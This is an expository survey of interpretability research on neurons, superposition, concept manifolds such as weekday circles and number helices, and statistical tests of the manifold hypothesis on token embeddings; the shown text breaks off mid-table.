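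A mode is a computational role, so two texts that look unrelated to a reader can belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way. This definition is reasonable for studying how a model works, but it differs from the one behind the older scores, which measured whether the texts that activate a neuron have an obvious theme.

The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways.

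- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** the researchers removed a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could at best repair.
- **Writing:** a model wrote new texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

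The first test is easy because it uses random text for comparison. The description "ships" can separate passages about the *Titanic* from random passages even if the neuron ignores every other ship. Simulation is more demanding because the predictions have to be right token by token and the score depends on how the model behaves.

Another control would be to repeat the whole procedure with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did for a probe on BERT. Detection is the test a random neuron is most likely to pass, because it may also respond to particular words.

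### What a neuron adds

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models they studied, a layer 28 neuron activates for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. These contexts are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't include the name.

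This is a natural measure because a neuron's output vector *w* is fixed. If a neuron promoted "John" with a component *a* and "banana" with a component *b*, *w* would have to contain *a* + *b*, and the neuron would promote both words every time it added *w*. Two unrelated output functions should therefore be visible in a single activation. Shone and Dunlap found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. They also tested their hypotheses about neurons by switching them off and by moving their outputs to other layers.

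This result is the most direct new evidence against the idea that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but it has three limits. A neuron could still respond to any number of unrelated inputs, so long as the output is the same. The result also doesn't count a neuron that promotes one concept by adding *w* and an unrelated one by subtracting it, because the neuron never does both at once. Finally, the result relies on the J-lens to interpret *w*.

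The J-lens translates a vector at some layer into the concepts it represents, using slopes like those in the linear maps for factual relations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that it averages these slopes over many token positions with equal weight, and that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Such an average could make a neuron look simpler than it is if the neuron's second function matters only in rare contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey reduce the noise by fitting separate maps to clusters of activations and combining the maps with learned weights.

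*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tested neurons as practical tools. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a neuron may have a single function that doesn't match the concept a researcher cares about.

### More neurons per token in larger models

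Tigges and colleagues' result about weak activations covers one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning every token uses every neuron. The study kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needs per token.

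The share of neurons needed per token fell as models got larger in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, it dropped from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
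| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Whether larger models are "cleaner" thus depends on the purpose. The falling share suggests that each neuron is more selective, but explaining one prediction completely gets harder because the explanation involves more neurons.

These figures don't contradict the circuits of about 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues studied only how the model chooses between two forms of a verb, and they held all other neurons at their average values. This test covers everything that helps predict the next token, and it sets the remaining neurons to zero.

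The original figure of 92.2% also looks less impressive when we include the shared expert, an extra MLP that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8%, but removed none from the shared expert. Counting those neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. It needs to keep 12% if all active neurons are ranked together.

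The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives mostly numbers, it can have neurons that respond only to numbers without distinguishing them from other tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

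### Which texts, and what counts as one concept

All of these measurements are averages over some collection of texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that this matters because people want interpretability to warn them about unfamiliar behaviour. A method that explains a model on ordinary web pages could fail on the texts where a warning would be most useful. The post suggests testing neurons on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, strings that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

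There are reasons to expect a difference. Shone and Dunlap cite work from 2021 in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The average loss can also hide rare failures. If removing weak activations raised the loss on one prediction in a thousand from 2 to 12, the average would rise by only 0.01, or 0.5% of the original loss. The three description tests have a similar weakness. Researchers write the descriptions from texts in which a neuron activates strongly, so the descriptions will omit any function that never appears in those texts.

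The choice of concepts is harder to settle with more data. For example, "John" as the name of a hacking tool and "John" as the name of an evangelist are two concepts if a concept is a meaning, but one if a concept is whatever the model does next. A general enough description can cover almost any two things, and a specific enough one can split a neuron for cars into hatchbacks and saloons. Requiring descriptions to predict something, such as activations on new texts or the effect of removing the neuron, keeps the choice from becoming arbitrary. By that standard, the evidence from 2026 is considerably better than that from 2023, but it mostly concerns strong activations and a handful of models.

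### Counting neurons and dimensions

Even if every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B carried exactly one concept, some of the neurons' output vectors would have to overlap. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so 458,752 neurons write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be at right angles to each other. Even a single layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

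We can derive the minimum possible overlap among *N* vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions from a table of all their dot products.

1. The diagonal consists of ones, so it adds up to *N*. This sum also equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues.
2. The table has a rank of at most *d*, so at most *d* eigenvalues are nonzero.
3. The squares of all entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For a fixed total *N*, this is smallest when *d* eigenvalues are equal to *N*/*d*, which gives *N*²/*d*.
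4. Subtracting the *N* ones on the diagonal and dividing by the *N*(*N* − 1) other entries shows that

average squared cosine ≥ (*N* − *d*) / (*d*(*N* − 1)).

For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 1/4, which corresponds to an absolute cosine of 0.5. The triangle from the toy model meets it exactly. For Llama's 458,752 output vectors, the bound corresponds to a typical cosine of about 1/64, the same as for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. No matter how training arranges these vectors, their average squared overlap can't be meaningfully smaller than that of random ones.

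Superposition in the stronger sense requires more recoverable features than dimensions. Overlapping vectors alone don't establish this, because many neurons might write the same output. The "John" neuron shows that different inputs can lead to one output, and several neurons could promote "John" in different circumstances. But to avoid superposition this way, the neurons would have to share at most 4,096 independent outputs, with 112 neurons per output on average. That would be a very small set of concepts for a model with as much knowledge as Llama.

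The model is unlikely to avoid overlap in general by reusing dimensions between layers. With such reuse, layer 5 might write "French" along some direction, and layer 25 might clear that direction and use it for "banana". But in Shone and Dunlap's experiments, a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Reuse between layers also wouldn't remove the overlap within one layer.

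The opposite assumption, that later layers can read every neuron's output separately, is just as doubtful. As with random feature directions, interference would grow with the square root of the number of active neurons. If 4,096 neurons were active with equal strength, the interference would typically be as large as the signal. This is only a rough guide, because real activations differ greatly in strength and related neurons probably write in similar directions. Still, a model that uses tens of thousands of neurons per token probably reads combined outputs most of the time. The number of features in the residual stream probably lies between the number of dimensions and the number of neurons.

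### Two places for superposition

The new evidence casts doubt on the claim that MLP neurons are in superposition, meaning that a layer holds more features than it has neurons, so each neuron has to serve unrelated ones. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) rejects this claim but expects something like superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saves, and that the residual stream needs compression far more than the MLP layers do. She also notes that VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into separate components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

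Her position fits the evidence well, and the count of neurons and dimensions supports her point about the residual stream, but her position depends on what counts as a feature. A model might store more facts than it has neurons, and if every fact is a feature, it would then have more features than neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One can describe this as facts in superposition across neurons, or as a smaller number of clean concepts that the model combines. The second description is more useful because it shows what each neuron contributes.

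Even if single neurons are interpretable, the residual stream could still hold more features than dimensions. Interpretable neurons make this more likely if they have many different outputs. There is therefore still reason to train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Training them on neuron activations needs more justification, because the network already provides a sparse set of units there.

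Superposition in the residual stream also complicates the connections between clean neurons. Let *w* be the vector that an early neuron adds to the stream, and *r* the weights with which a later neuron reads from it. Leaving normalisation aside, the strength of their direct connection is *r*·*w*. Two layers of Llama-3.1-8B have about 206 million such connections between them, all passing through the same 4,096 dimensions. So a neuron for tax law and a neuron for ships will usually have a nonzero connection, even if it serves no purpose in the model.

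In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call connections of this kind interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that even a perfect set of features would have them, because the features still communicate through the low-dimensional stream. Some of these connections are large but join components that are never active together, so someone reading the weights would mistake them for important links. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. To read a model's program from its weights, one therefore has to know which neurons are active together and which connections affect the output, as well as what every neuron does.

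## Concepts represented as curves and surfaces

A direction can represent how strongly a feature is present. The values of dates, temperatures and numbers also have an order, and some are closer together than others. Researchers have found that activations for several concepts like these lie along curves or surfaces. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". There is plenty of evidence, but finding activations that lie along a curve is much easier than showing that the model uses the curve.

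### A curve that linear probes can read

A concept manifold is the set of points that represent the values of one concept, with similar values close together. Moving along a feature's direction makes the feature stronger or weaker, whereas moving along a concept manifold changes the concept's value, say from Monday to Tuesday. The manifold is smaller than the subspace that contains it. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional plane, and most points in the plane aren't on the circle. Finding a curve for one concept is not evidence for the manifold hypothesis about a whole layer, which is that all the layer's activations lie on or near one smooth, low-dimensional manifold.

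Suppose the weekdays are equally spaced on a circle. Let *u* and *v* be orthogonal directions of length 1, and let *θ* be a day's angle, starting at 0° for Monday and increasing by about 51° per day. The point for a day is

cos(*θ*) *u* + sin(*θ*) *v*.

A point at angle *θ* has a dot product of cos(*θ*) with *u* and sin(*θ*) with *v*, so two linear probes recover its exact position. One probe is enough to detect a single day. The dot product with Wednesday's point is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for all other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday.

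A circle therefore refutes only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

### Weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores. For the separability score, they rotate the plane and measure how well one coordinate predicts the other at each angle. Latitude and longitude may be independent at some angle, but the coordinates of points on a circle never are, because a point at the far right can't also be at the top. For the mixture score, they find the narrow, flat band that contains the largest share of the points. If seven values each had their own orthogonal direction, a flat slice could contain six of them, but a straight line passes through at most two of seven points on a circle.

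To find candidates, the researchers grouped sparse autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity. They then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, this produced circles for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the combined scores. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The first principal component was usually the feature's intensity, which changes the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

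They then gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a circle can exist without helping the model to do calendar arithmetic.

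In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation at the starting day to another day's point on the circle and set the part of the activation outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane the autoencoder found at layer 8 of Mistral 7B worked slightly less well there than a plane fitted with labels at the same layer. But the autoencoder's plane also worked at layer 6, where the label-fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect. This makes it unlikely that the circle is just a product of fitting.

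The intervention shows that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, but not that they add by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does the addition with general-purpose number features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12. Changing the starting month on the circle would change the answer under either method.

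### Numbers on a helix

Those number features resemble ones that Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had found in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the activation for a number *a* between 0 and 99 as a combination of nine functions: *a* itself, and

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A circle combined with a line gives a helix, and this representation combines four circles with the same line. The circle with period 10 represents the number's last digit, and the functions with period 2 represent whether the number is odd or even.

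According to their account, GPT-J adds two numbers in four steps.

1. The activations at *a* and *b* represent the two numbers as helices.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy this information to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 combine it into a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

On the circle for the last digit, each unit is 36°. The number 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Together they make 540°, which is the same angle as 180°, the position of 5, and 7 + 8 = 15 does end in 5. Adding the two vectors would not add the angles, because

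cos(*α* + *β*) = cos(*α*) cos(*β*) − sin(*α*) sin(*β*)

contains products. The MLPs would have to compute or approximate them, and the researchers couldn't isolate this step.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they replaced the activation at *a* in one prompt with the helix fit for another number and measured how much the logit of the answer for that number rose. The table compares the helix fit's effect with that of the full activation, nine principal components and a polynomial with nine terms.

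| Task | Full activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix performs better than the nine principal components, even though no nine dimensions capture more of the variation than those do. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. These results are good evidence that the model uses the helix for these two tasks. In the last three rows the principal components perform better, so the activations probably contain further structure that the helix doesn't capture.

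### Counting characters in a line

The most complete account of a model computing with curves is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many texts have a maximum line width, so a model has to predict a newline when the next word won't fit. For example, if the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, there is no room for a space and "aluminum.", which take up ten. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the lengths itself.

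A linear probe's high accuracy is poor evidence that a feature is one-dimensional. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 followed a winding curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation.

Representing the counts along a straight line would require either a huge range of vector lengths or tiny gaps between neighbouring counts, and normalisation makes differences in length hard to use. A linear map can also rotate a curve to compare it with another curve, as the model does in the third of these steps, but it can only stretch or flip a line.

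1. **Counting:** Token embeddings contain information about token length. Five important attention heads in layer 0 estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but their sum is curved. Heads in layer 1 make the estimate more precise.
2. **Measuring the width:** The activations at newline tokens represent the length of the line that has just ended, on a similar curve.
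3. **Comparing:** "Boundary heads" rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine between matching points rises from at most 0.25 to almost 1. A boundary head therefore attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full.
4. **Refining:** One boundary head can't tell 5 remaining characters from 17. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.
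5. **Deciding:** Late in the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a newline, and changing the count within it changed where the model broke the line. The researchers also used the mechanism to find a character pair that disrupts the newline prediction. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes, and inserting it into ordinary text without changing the length of the line drew the heads' attention away from the newline. Most of the 180 other pairs tested had only a moderate effect.

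The exact shape may matter less than the information it carries. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared training a model on line breaking with training its activations to follow an idealised helix. Over the full range of counts, the helix-trained model matched the helix better, with an *R*² of 0.34 versus 0.19. But its line-breaking error was larger, at 7.3 characters versus 4.6.

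### Distance along a curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) explain how distances on such a curve could have meaning. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as dates and the number of days between them. They then make two assumptions.

- **Continuous correspondence:** each value has its own point, and small changes in one mean small changes in the other. A cyclical concept must then form a closed loop, and a concept with two ends an open curve.
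- **Local similarity:** for nearby values, the cosine between their points depends only on the distance between the values, and falls as the distance grows.

Suppose all points have length 1. The squared distance between two points with cosine *c* is 2 − 2*c*. If two values are a small distance *δ* apart, the second assumption gives

*c* ≈ 1 − *sδ*²

for some positive number *s*, so the points are about √(2*s*) × *δ* apart. One can divide a longer path into many small steps, and the factor √(2*s*) is the same for each. The length of the path along the curve is therefore proportional to the distance between the values. On a circle of radius 1, for instance, *c* = cos(*δ*) ≈ 1 − *δ*²/2, so *s* is 1/2 and the factor is 1.

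This works only along the curve. Opposite points on that circle are 3.14 apart along the circle but 2 apart in a straight line. The assumption also doesn't restrict the cosine similarity between distant points.

In activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century appeared along the curve in almost perfect order but weren't equally spaced. The distances fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. The scale is plausible because GPT-2 came out in 2019, but the researchers adopted it only after equal spacing had failed.

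They also tested embeddings of whole texts from an OpenAI model. Distances between dates fitted a circle with a correlation of 0.97, while the evidence for colours was weaker. Both results required reducing the embeddings to a few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure too. The theory may therefore describe only part of how the model represents similarity.

### Shapes from word statistics

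Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur together. Word embedding models such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate

log [*P*(both words) / (*P*(first word) × *P*(second word))],

which is positive for words that appear together more often than chance. For months, this quantity depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers proved that this symmetry is enough to produce a circle.

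Four seasons show why. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. These vectors have exactly those dot products:

| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Spring | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| Summer | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |
| Autumn | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

The first entry is the same for all four seasons, and the other two place them on a circle in calendar order. Any other set of vectors with these dot products has the same shape, apart from rotations and reflections. The twelve months also have smaller circles for faster cycles, which add ripples to the main circle. A sequence with two ends, such as the years of a century, gives an open curve.

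The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also matched the activations of large language models. The months still formed a circle in the word embeddings after the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months. The use of other words also depends on the season. "Ski", for instance, appears more often with "December" than with "August", and a handful of such words was enough to recover the order of the months.

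In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) produced the circles in their toy models by training on lists of the words in pieces of internet text. The models gave similar directions to words that tended to occur together, especially when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

A model can therefore form a circle because of correlations in text, whether or not it needs one for a computation. This would explain why GPT-2 has a circle of months but can't do the month problems.

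### Adding manifolds together

Real activations represent many concepts at once. In the additive mixture of manifolds proposed by Bhalla and colleagues, an activation is

*x* = sum over the active concepts *i* of *fᵢ*(*mᵢ*),

where *mᵢ* is a position on concept *i*'s manifold and *fᵢ* maps it to a point in activation space. For a text about a hot Wednesday, the sum would include one point on the weekday circle and one on the temperature curve. With rays as the manifolds, this is the linear picture. Superposition occurs when the subspaces that contain the manifolds have more dimensions in total than the activation space. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

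An experiment by Gupta and colleagues supports the idea of a sum. They took web texts ending in a weekday and made six copies of each, ending in the other six days. Changing the context mostly moved all seven activations by the same amount in the same direction, as it would if the context added its own terms to the sum. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the typical spread of activations for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius. Context also changed the circle's size, which fits the formula if a manifold includes intensity, as in the cone that Engels and colleagues describe.

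Under the formula, the shape of a whole layer also depends on how many concepts are active. The sums of one point from each of two circles generally form a surface, and three circles give a three-dimensional shape. If the number of active concepts varies from token to token, the activations should therefore form pieces of different dimension. Finding that individual concepts form perfectly smooth manifolds would then be evidence against the whole layer forming a single smooth manifold.

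### Seven points don't make a curve

Fitting a curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week is not evidence that a model represents anything between those days. Engels and colleagues noticed that most of their weekday activations sat at the corners of a heptagon, and they looked for intermediate values. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

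Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, so the shift may have little to do with time.

When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations still stayed close to the angle of one of the days instead of filling the gap between them. As the sentence became less certain, they moved towards the centre of the circle, and at an even split their average radius was 21–27% smaller. Later layers were least sensitive to small changes near the seven days and more sensitive in between, which suggests seven separate states. However, the researchers caution that low sensitivity may not reliably mark where natural activations occur.

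For weekdays, the evidence favours seven states arranged in a circle. This conclusion may not apply to colours or other concepts that vary continuously. The evidence for a curve is stronger for character counts, because 150 values were measured and the model's boundary heads rotate the curve as a whole.

### Plots that bend by themselves

Much of the evidence for curves comes from principal component plots, and plots of ordered data tend to bend. Karkada and colleagues derived the shape for a sequence with two ends in which similarity falls with distance. If the similarity falls slowly, the position *t*, running from −1 to 1, appears in the plot at roughly

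*x* = sin(90° × *t*), *y* = cos(180° × *t*),

apart from shifts and stretching. Since cos(2*α*) = 1 − 2 sin²(*α*), it follows that *y* = 1 − 2*x*², which is a parabola. Other pairs of components give waves and loops.

The bend is in the vectors themselves, not just in the plot. But we can infer little more from a U-shaped plot of years than that the model represents nearby years as more similar than distant ones. Ripples are just as unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues took points around a circle in 150 dimensions, each similar only to its neighbours, and reduced them to five dimensions. The resulting curve had ripples like those in the character-count curve.

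Plots can also make shapes look simpler than they are. The weekday and month circles from Mistral 7B look round in two dimensions, but Modell and colleagues showed that they weave up and down in a third.

The choice of prompts matters too. Bhalla and colleagues used templates in which little changed except the age, temperature or other value under study, so the main principal components had to reflect that concept. This is a reasonable way to isolate one term of the sum, but it doesn't show where activations lie in ordinary text. In the web texts that Gupta and colleagues used, the spread for a single weekday was 0.65 times the circle's radius before they removed the effect of context, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart.

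### Comparing rival shapes

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) developed SMDS, a three-step method for comparing a proposed shape with alternatives.

1. Label each activation with a value, such as a date between 0 and 1, and calculate how far apart any two labels should be under each shape. On a line, 1 January and 31 December are a distance of 1 apart. On a circle they are almost 0 apart, and for separate clusters all different labels are equally far apart.
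2. For each shape, find the linear projection of the activations to three dimensions that best reproduces those distances.
3. On activations not used for fitting, calculate the stress,

*S* = sum of (projected distance − ideal distance)² / sum of (ideal distance)²,

over all pairs. The shape with the lowest stress wins.

The table shows the winners at the last token of the prompt, which were the same for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

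| What the prompt was about | Best shape |
|---|---|
| Order of calendar dates | Circle |
| Which date falls in a given season | Clusters |
| Years of historical events | Semicircle |
| How often something happens | Line with a logarithmic scale |

The prompts about order and season contained the same dates and differed only in the question, so the shape for dates depends on the task. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map. The logarithmic scale for frequency is less certain, because the researchers' own labels were logarithmically spaced.

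Several shapes often had similar stress, and the researchers needed repeated resampling to separate them. Fits to random labels were much worse, which rules out simple overfitting. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding noise to two of the dimensions that SMDS found reduced accuracy, whereas noise in fewer than 100 random dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model uses the information in those two dimensions, but not that the values form a particular shape, because the noise would do similar damage if they formed a line or clusters.

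A more basic problem is that a linear projection can create a circle. Suppose each of the twelve months had its own orthogonal direction, with no order among them. One could still choose a projection that sends each direction to the right place on a circle, and the projection would also work for new sentences about the same months. Putting the months in a random order and fitting a new circle would reveal this, because the new circle would fit just as well. Shuffling the labels of individual sentences would not be enough.

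The circles that Engels and colleagues found in principal components are less open to this objection, because principal components don't use labels. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoid the problem with their helix by predicting the activation from the number *a* instead of the number from the activation, since nine functions of *a* could not reproduce a hundred unrelated directions.

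## The statistical test that token embeddings fail

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested the manifold hypothesis on the token embeddings of four language models and rejected it for all four. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the test rejected the hypothesis at about one token in a thousand, which is close to the false alarm rate its threshold allows. The paper also predicts that certain tokens make a model's answers unstable, but its theorems don't imply this.

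### Cusps, pinch points and reach

A smooth curve looks straight when magnified enough, and a smooth surface looks flat. This never happens at a singularity. One kind of singularity is a cusp, where a curve comes to a sharp point and both of its branches leave in the same direction. Another is a pinch point, where two regions touch at a single point. A third occurs where a curve meets a surface, so the space changes from one dimension to two.

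Some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points. One therefore passes through all 50,257 of GPT-2's token embeddings, though it would have to bend very sharply. The manifold hypothesis can fail a test only if it limits how sharply the manifold may bend.

Robinson and colleagues use the reach as their limit, which is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. A circle of radius 2 has a reach of 2, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Two parallel sheets that are 1 apart have a reach of 0.5, because a point halfway between them has a nearest point on each. A flat plane has infinite reach, and two crossing lines have a reach of zero. Robinson and colleagues test the hypothesis that the tokens are a random sample from a manifold whose reach is at least some chosen value.

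The researchers also tested a looser hypothesis, based on fiber bundles, that allows for noise. A fiber bundle is a base with a copy of the same small shape, called the fiber, at every point. In a long ribbon, for example, the length is the base and the width is the fiber. The intended interpretation is that a token's position along the base carries meaning and its position within the fiber is mostly noise. The noise can have any number of dimensions, as long as the number is the same for every token.

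### Counting neighbours

The test estimates dimension by drawing a ball around a token and counting the tokens inside. On an evenly filled line, doubling the radius doubles the count. On a sheet it multiplies the count by 4, and in a solid by 8. In *D* dimensions, the count *N* within radius *r* is proportional to *r*ᴰ, so

log *N* = *D* log *r* + constant.

On a plot with logarithmic axes, the counts form a straight line with slope *D*.

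Around a token in the middle of a ribbon, a ball narrower than the ribbon contains a full disc of tokens, so the slope is 2. A ball much wider than the ribbon contains only a section of its length, so the slope falls to 1. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025), which applies the method to a reinforcement learning game, shows the same effect for a surface thickened into a solid slab, where the slope starts at 3 and falls to 2. Robinson and colleagues' first theorem generalises this by showing that small balls give the dimension of the whole bundle and larger balls give the dimension of the base, which is never higher.

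The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for a token if the slope changes by a statistically significant amount in either direction. If the change is an increase, the test also rejects the fiber bundle hypothesis. The researchers looked for changes at smaller and larger radii, but only below the reach they had chosen.

Three GPT-2 tokens illustrate the method. For "#", the slope stays at about 53. For "¢", it changes at a radius of 3.9. For "$", it changes at 3.8 and again at 4.0, where it rises. None of these changes was strong enough for a rejection in the actual results. A token that passes may still sit at a singularity, because the test can reject the hypothesis but can't confirm it.

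### A strand beside a sheet

Suppose a dense strand of tokens runs alongside a sparse sheet of tokens, so close that we can ignore the gap. A ball of radius *r* around a token on the strand contains 100*r* tokens from the strand and 10*r*² from the sheet.

| Radius | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on the strand | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens on the sheet | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
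| Total | 10.1 | 110 | 2,000 | 110,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Slope since the previous radius | – | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 1.96 |

Small balls contain almost nothing but the strand, so the slope starts near 1. As the balls grow, the sheet fills more of them and the slope rises towards 2. A ribbon produces the opposite pattern, and no amount of uniform noise would turn one pattern into the other.

The example also shows why a rejection is ambiguous. If the strand is attached to the sheet, the space has a singularity. If a tiny gap separates them, each piece is smooth, but their combined reach is only half the gap. The counts look the same in both cases, so Robinson and colleagues describe a rejected token's neighbourhood as either singular or highly curved.

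Which tokens fail depends on the reach they chose. They chose it by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens because, as they reasonably point out, reach is hard to estimate from data. If the true reach is smaller than their value, some rejected tokens may lie on a smooth but sharply bent manifold.

Plots can't settle the question either, because projecting embeddings into fewer dimensions can create cusps and pinch points. Even a smooth helix casts a shadow with cusps when the light comes from the right angle. In a plot of the tokens around "ember" in Mistral-7B, the researchers identify "ember" and "P" as possible cusps and ":" and "ly" as possible pinch points, but the plot shows only three of 4,096 dimensions.

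### The rejected tokens

The four models date from 2019 to 2023. Besides GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, they include Llemma-7B, a model for mathematics.

| | GPT-2 | Llemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50,257 | 32,016 | 32,016 | 50,254 |
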